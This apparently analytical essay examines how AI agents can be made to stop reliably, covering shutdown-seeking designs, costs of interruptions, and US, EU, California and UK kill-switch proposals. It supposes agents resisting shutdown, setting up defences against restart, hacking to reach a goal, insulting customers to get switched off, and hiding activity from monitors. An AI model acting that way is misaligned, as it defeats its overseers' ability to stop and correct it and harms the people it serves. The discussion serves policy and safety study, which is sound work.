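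In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) suggest that deadlines could prevent an agent from working endlessly to make sure it has succeeded, but they note that an agent unsure of the time might keep working past the deadline.

### Agents that seek shutdown

Goldstein and Robinson propose an agent whose only final goal is to be shut down. People would keep it from reaching this goal until it had done useful work, for example by locking its shutdown button in a safe and offering to open the safe in return for completed tasks. If the agent learned to hack, it would use this ability to open the safe and shut itself down instead of harming anyone.

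An agent that aims to be shut down may have faster ways to achieve this than doing good work. If a report takes five hours but insulting customers gets the agent switched off in five minutes, it will insult the customers. Goldstein and Robinson suggest responding to misbehaviour with a "slow shutdown", which would leave the agent running with too little computing power to do anything more. Misbehaving would then be a slower way to get shut down than doing its job. The operator would still have to anticipate the different ways the agent could misbehave.

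They also suggest using these agents only during development, to test whether the process is safe, and then selling agents with ordinary goals. This keeps the product as useful as it would otherwise be, but it lacks the disposition that made the test agents safe.

Shutdown-seeking also fits poorly with resumable work. An agent that wants a temporary shutdown might first set up defences to stop people from disabling it permanently. If it wants a permanent shutdown, an operator who plans to restart it the next morning gives it a reason to prevent the restart.

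Neither deadlines nor shutdown-seeking has much experimental support. Cullen and colleagues list only three proposals with experimental validation: safely interruptible algorithms, Hudson's transformation and POST.

### Overuse and workarounds

Reducing the time lost to each stop can increase the total time lost if people stop agents more often. A team that saves its agent's work hourly and stops the agent once a day loses an average of 30 minutes of work a day. If the team starts saving every ten minutes but stops the agent eight times a day, it loses an average of 40 minutes, plus the time needed to check and restart the agent after each stop.

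Automatic controls that hold up risky actions can also make an agent less successful at its tasks. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested models that held up any of an agent's actions that seemed risky. The strictest model reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 runs, but it held up 78% of actions. In 560 of those runs, no attack succeeded with or without it, yet it reduced task success from 26.4% to 16.3%.

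Users may respond to frequent interruptions by avoiding the control altogether. Check Point warns of this, according to ETN, and many Claude Code users did so by turning off permission requests. If users run agents outside the system that an external stop covers, the stop won't be available in an emergency.

Stops that are too disruptive also cause harm, because people hesitate to use them. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), users of an ordinary agent were reluctant to correct it because they feared it would redo everything and break the spreadsheet. With an agent that paused after each step, they felt more in control and could make corrections more efficiently, and the quality of the result was no lower.

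Stops that lose less work also make false alarms less harmful. In the earlier example where one job in a thousand fails, wrongly stopping one good run in 200 cancelled the benefit of a perfect stop. If a wrongly stopped run could resume and keep 90% of its value, that break-even rate would rise to one in 20. Operators can check whether they are stopping agents too often by recording how many stops revealed a real problem. If most didn't, they can require stronger evidence before stopping an agent and still limit the work lost in each stop.

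## Laws and standards that bind every competitor

A developer that gives up some capability to make its agents stop reliably may lose customers to one that doesn't. A law that requires every developer's agents to stop reliably removes this disadvantage, at least in the country that passes it. Developers don't always need such a law, because having fewer incidents may save them more money than the lost customers would have brought in.

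### When a common rule helps

Suppose two firms sell similar agents and each earns $100 million a quarter. Making its agents shutdownable costs a firm $5 million a quarter. If only one firm does it, $25 million of that firm's business moves to the other. A firm with unrestricted agents loses $15 million a quarter through incidents that a reliable stop would have prevented. The firms' quarterly profits, in millions of dollars, are:

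| | B's agents are shutdownable | B's agents are unrestricted |
|---|---|---|
| **A's agents are shutdownable** | A 95, B 95 | A 70, B 110 |
| **A's agents are unrestricted** | A 110, B 70 | A 85, B 85 |

Whatever B does, A earns $15 million more with unrestricted agents, and the same is true for B. Both firms therefore choose unrestricted agents and earn $85 million each, although each would earn $95 million if both made their agents shutdownable. Economists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. A rule requiring both to make their agents shutdownable would raise each firm's profit by $10 million.

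Let τ be the cost of making agents shutdownable, s the business that a firm loses by doing so alone, and h the incident losses that fall on a firm with unrestricted agents. Each firm will choose unrestricted agents if

**h < τ + s**

which here means if h is below $30 million. If h were $40 million, both firms would make their agents shutdownable without any law. If h were below $5 million, both would earn less under a common rule and would probably oppose it. The rule could still be worthwhile if incidents harm other people. If each unrestricted firm causes x of harm to outsiders, the rule does more good than harm when h + x is greater than τ.

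Some supporters of legislation think customers will prefer agents that can be shut down. In a press release from Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, predicts that developers who can shut down their agents will "win customers their competitors can't". If he is right, s is negative and firms will make their agents stoppable because it is profitable, so his prediction is a better argument for selling such agents than for requiring them by law.

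Customers don't yet seem to care as much as Beall expects. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* cites a survey by the software company Kiteworks of 459 security and compliance professionals, in which 79% had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, compared with the 60% Kiteworks had forecast. Some of these organisations may want a reliable way to stop agents and not know how to get one, but few have made it a condition of using them.

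A law also has to make breaking it unprofitable. In the example, a firm with unrestricted agents would have to expect to lose more than another $15 million a quarter. If inspectors catch one violation in three, the fine must be over $45 million. The law doesn't change the payoffs if nobody tests whether agents stop.

### The stop button in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it, who usually work for the business that uses it, can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. A general-purpose coding agent isn't high-risk unless somebody uses it for one of the purposes the Act lists as high-risk.

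Before selling a high-risk system, the provider has to show that it meets the Act's requirements. For most of the listed uses, providers assess this themselves. The Act sets no pass rate for the stop button and doesn't say how quickly the system must halt. A provider could meet the stop requirement with an external stop alone, but would be in breach if the agent evaded it.

The duty was set to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force that July postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. As of December 2026, no provider has to comply yet. Once the duty applies, the maximum fine will be €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

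### Three proposals in the US Congress

The most detailed American proposal is the House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July. It covers AI systems whose development would take more than $100 million of computing at market prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others online and earn at least $500 million a year from it.

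The proposed US AI Kill Switch Act would require the companies it covers to be able to stop an AI system from processing requests, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the system down completely. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take these steps. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself, since officials would have no direct access to its servers under the bill.

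The bill does not require routine tests of the switch. Officials must check by audit or inspection that the switch worked, but only after the company reports that it has carried out an emergency order. The company must act "as soon as practicable", with no limit in minutes or hours. Under OpenAI's internal rule for its most severe monitoring alerts, Gulf News reports, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

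These duties concern stopping an agent from outside, but the bill would also give developers a reason to care whether their agents resist being stopped. The incidents that can lead to an emergency order include ten deaths, $100 million in damage, interference with a lawful instruction to shut down, and an AI system hiding its activity from a monitor. A developer whose agent resisted such an instruction could therefore have its product suspended even if nobody had been hurt.

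However, the bill excludes anything that happens during "structured testing". That exclusion may cover the July attack on Hugging Face, because the attack began in a test and involved a model that DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) describes as pre-release. Lieu's office nevertheless presents the bill as a response to that attack.

The ordinary fine is up to $2 million a day, or $730 million a year. That is more than the smallest covered company earns from its system, but only about 1% of the $70 billion in annual revenue that Axios reported for OpenAI. A company of that size would save money by complying only if compliance cost less than about 1% of its revenue. An external stop probably costs less than that, but training an agent to stop might not. The fine for ignoring an emergency order is ten times as high.

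The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in September, mainly concerns organisations that have agents running on their networks. It directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards for finding every agent on a network, verifying who built it, monitoring it, and revoking its access at any time. According to Gottheimer's office, in *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), federal agencies and contractors would have to build these safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents. For everyone else, the standards would be guidance. Revoking access stops an agent from the outside, and the office's summary describes no test of whether an agent obeys an order. One of the bill's backers is Palo Alto Networks, which sells products for controlling agents.

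John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act is the simplest of the three. It would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch, and the company would decide whether to use it. Kennedy tried to fast-track the bill through the Senate on 16 September. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports Rand Paul's objection that such an open-ended requirement could cover search engines and medical software. Paul proposed a committee to study the risks instead. On 24 September, Tom Kean introduced a House bill with the same name.

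None of these bills was close to a vote that autumn. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators in both parties expected no AI legislation to advance. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the Senate's bipartisan talks on AI safety had stalled by 29 September, and that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the November election.

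### California, Seoul and the British guidance

California came close to a shutdown law in 2024. Under SB 1047, a developer could not have begun training a model at a cost of more than $100 million without first being able to shut it down fully, including any copies the developer controlled. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large systems, whatever the risk, according to his veto message as quoted in R Street Institute's *California's AI contradiction*.

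On 18 September 2026, Newsom ordered a panel of experts to draft guidance on AI safety and to consider a kill switch for advanced systems, according to The Indian Express (2026). Gulf News reports that the panel is also to consider independent checks that emergency shutoffs work. Such checks would go further than the AI Kill Switch Act, under which officials verify a shutdown only after an emergency order. But Newsom's order doesn't yet require any developer to be able to shut down its systems.

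At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI voluntarily promised to set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they can't keep the risks below them. A company that breaks this promise faces no penalty. CNET's *AI 'Kill Switch' Promised by Tech Heavyweights. What It Means for Safety* reported that the companies had agreed to build a kill switch into their AI tools, but the promise covers the companies' own decisions, so it doesn't require a switch for a running agent or a test of the agent's disposition.

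In August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy agents, which includes advice on stopping them externally. An agent is often a small program that sends requests to a model running elsewhere and acts on the replies. If an administrator ends the program on one server, another copy may carry on. According to Gulf News, emergency controls under the guidance may therefore need to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the infrastructure that runs their models. Without those links, an agent can't work out its next step.

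None of these measures directly requires developers to train agents that accept shutdown. They could make all competitors share the burden of building an external stop, but a developer who also took on the added burden of training agents to accept shutdown, or the loss of total return from neutrality, would still bear it alone. A law could also cover whether agents are disposed to accept shutdown, by requiring them to pass a drill in which they are ordered to stand down while they still have access to their tools.

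### Sudden shutdowns

Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro that switching off a widely used model could disrupt businesses overnight. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security says small companies are most at risk because they are more likely to depend on a single model. The damage could exceed the harm the shutdown was meant to prevent.

The AI Kill Switch Act deals with part of this problem. An order must be proportionate to the incident. Officials writing the rules must consider the risk to critical infrastructure and milder steps, such as slowing a system down, disabling one capability, or moving its users to an earlier version.

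A mistaken order could still do a lot of damage. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, the Secretary then has five days to answer, and the order stays in force throughout. If customers lost $15 million a day without the service, a seven-day shutdown would cost them $105 million, more than the $100 million in damage that counts as an incident.

Without a dedicated law, the government could still shut down AI models. According to Lieu's office, the Department of Commerce had already used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities. An export law isn't designed for this purpose, and a dedicated law could at least set out the milder steps and the right of appeal in advance.

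A shutdown switch is also a security risk, because hackers who gained control of it could turn off a service that hospitals or banks rely on, as The Indian Express points out. The House and Senate proposals both avoid a single point of failure by leaving the switch with each company. But under Kennedy's version, the company would also have to decide when to shut down its own source of revenue.

### Copies that no single switch can reach

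A provider can switch off a model on its own servers, but if it publishes the model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers, where the provider can't switch it off. In IT Brew, Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security compares a universal off-switch to shutting down the internet globally.

This means no one can promise a universal switch, but it is not a reason against requiring a switch for hosted models, which include the leading products from OpenAI and Anthropic. If a copy runs elsewhere, organisations can still block it from their own networks. Some experts would build switches into the chips that run AI, but redesigning chips without making them slower could take years, according to The Indian Express.

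A trained disposition to accept shutdown has an advantage here because it is part of the model's weights, so a downloaded copy starts out with it. The person running the copy can order it to stop, even though the developer can't. But that person can also retrain it to ignore such orders, so the disposition protects better against accidents than against people who want an agent that won't stop.

### Large firms and foreign rivals

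Compliance tends to be a heavier burden for small firms. If building and testing a switch costs $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a firm earning $500 million and 25% for one earning $20 million. The AI Kill Switch Act spares firms below its revenue threshold this cost, but a firm earning $400 million could then sell unrestricted agents in competition with firms that have to comply.

Stanciuc reports that Rahm Emanuel, a former White House chief of staff, told the Associated Press he had never known an industry to ask for regulation as AI companies were doing. We would expect this of firms in the prisoner's dilemma above, which all do better under a common rule, but also of large firms that hoped to burden smaller rivals. We therefore can't tell from the companies' support whether the rule is a good one.

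In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also objects that companies would do the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. This would matter most if customers already chose agents for how reliably they stop, but there is little sign that they do. A minimum that includes a published test score could also give companies something to compete on.

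His other objection is that American law doesn't govern Chinese systems, so it could put American developers at a disadvantage. Suppose that in the example a law covers all sales in A's home country but none abroad, where B sells unrestricted agents. A earns at a rate of 95 at home and 70 abroad. If it does half its business in each, it averages 82.5, slightly less than the 85 it would earn with no law anywhere. A gains from the law only if it does more than 60% of its business at home, or if it can sell a different version abroad.

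Whether a law can bind foreign firms in their own countries depends on how legislators write it. The EU's Act applies to any provider that puts a system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. The American bill defines covered companies by their revenue and how they offer the system, not by their nationality. It could therefore cover a Chinese company with a large hosted service in the United States, although American officials would have difficulty inspecting the company. They would have even more difficulty with a Chinese model that Americans had downloaded and run themselves.

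Reason also calls the bill a knee-jerk reaction to the Hugging Face attack, but the bill's text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

### Liability, insurance and public purchasing

Governments can change the payoffs without specifying how an agent must stop, for example by making firms liable for harm to other people. Suppose an unrestricted firm causes $20 million a quarter of harm to outsiders, on top of its own $15 million loss. If it had to pay for all the harm to outsiders, h would be $35 million, above the $30 million threshold, and both firms would make their agents shutdownable. If victims recovered only half their losses, h would be $25 million and neither firm would do so.

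The AI LEAD Act, which Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin proposed in 2025, would treat AI systems as products, so that people harmed by them could sue. A developer would be liable if its failure to take reasonable care caused the harm, according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025). Courts would have to decide whether reasonable care includes a reliable way to shut an agent down, and standards like those planned at NIST could help them. Unlike a fixed rule, this approach would let a developer find the cheapest way to avoid harm. However, victims would have to prove their case, and they would be paid only after the damage had occurred.

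Insurance turns a rare, large loss into a regular bill that a firm can weigh when it chooses an agent. But it helps only if the premium depends on how reliably the agent stops. If both firms in the example paid the same premium, the insurer would cover the unrestricted firm's incidents and that firm's h would fall to zero. Unrestricted agents would then be more attractive than they were without insurance. Governments could require firms to carry insurance, but insurers would still need to test agents to set fair prices, and none could cover a catastrophe larger than its reserves.

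Governments can also use their buying power. If each firm earned $20 million a quarter in profit from government contracts, and would lose those contracts by selling unrestricted agents, the loss would be enough to change its choice. The Stop Rogue AI Act uses this approach for federal purchasing. A firm could get around it by selling a shutdownable agent to the government and an unrestricted one to everyone else, unless maintaining two versions cost more than the firm gained.

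California already uses purchasing in a related way. In March 2026, Governor Newsom ordered state officials to plan new contracting rules that would vet AI companies partly on how they explain their safeguards. The Governor of California's *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026) lists safeguards against illegal content, bias, and violations of civil rights and free speech. Adding shutdown test results to such a process would be a small change and wouldn't need a vote in Congress.

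### Agreements between laboratories

Amodei's September 2026 proposal addresses rivalry directly. He called for independent auditors with the same access as employees, and for AI companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. He also wanted democratic governments to seek coordination with China. The Indian Express reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis broadly agreed, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and the investor David Sacks opposed the idea.

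The proposal addresses the speed of development and doesn't require any agent to stop on request. It could still make shutdownable agents more common, because teams in Armstrong and colleagues' racing model take more precautions when they care less about losing.

The difficulty is that each company can gain by breaking the agreement. Suppose the two firms agree to sell only shutdownable agents, with no law to enforce it. A firm that cheats earns 110 a quarter instead of 95 until the other notices. If both then sell unrestricted agents, it earns 85 from that point on. Let δ be the weight that the firm gives to next quarter's profit compared with this quarter's, and k the number of quarters before the other firm notices. Keeping the agreement pays if

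**δ<sup>k</sup> > 0.6**

For a firm to keep the agreement, δ, the weight it gives next quarter's profit, has to be above 0.6 if cheating comes to light after one quarter and above 0.88 if it takes a year. An ordinary business uses a weight of about 0.97, so it would keep the agreement even if cheating could stay hidden for four years. The agreement is in danger when a firm believes the next few quarters will decide who wins the race, because later profits will then matter very little to it. Several AI companies have described their progress in roughly those terms.

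Auditors inside the companies would shorten the time before anyone notices a breach of the agreement. They would have to check both how fast a company is training new models and how its agents respond to stop orders, because a company could keep to the agreed pace and still sell agents that are hard to stop. Competition law is another obstacle, since regulators may treat an agreement between rivals to hold back their products as a cartel. A government could remove that risk by approving the agreement or writing its terms into law.
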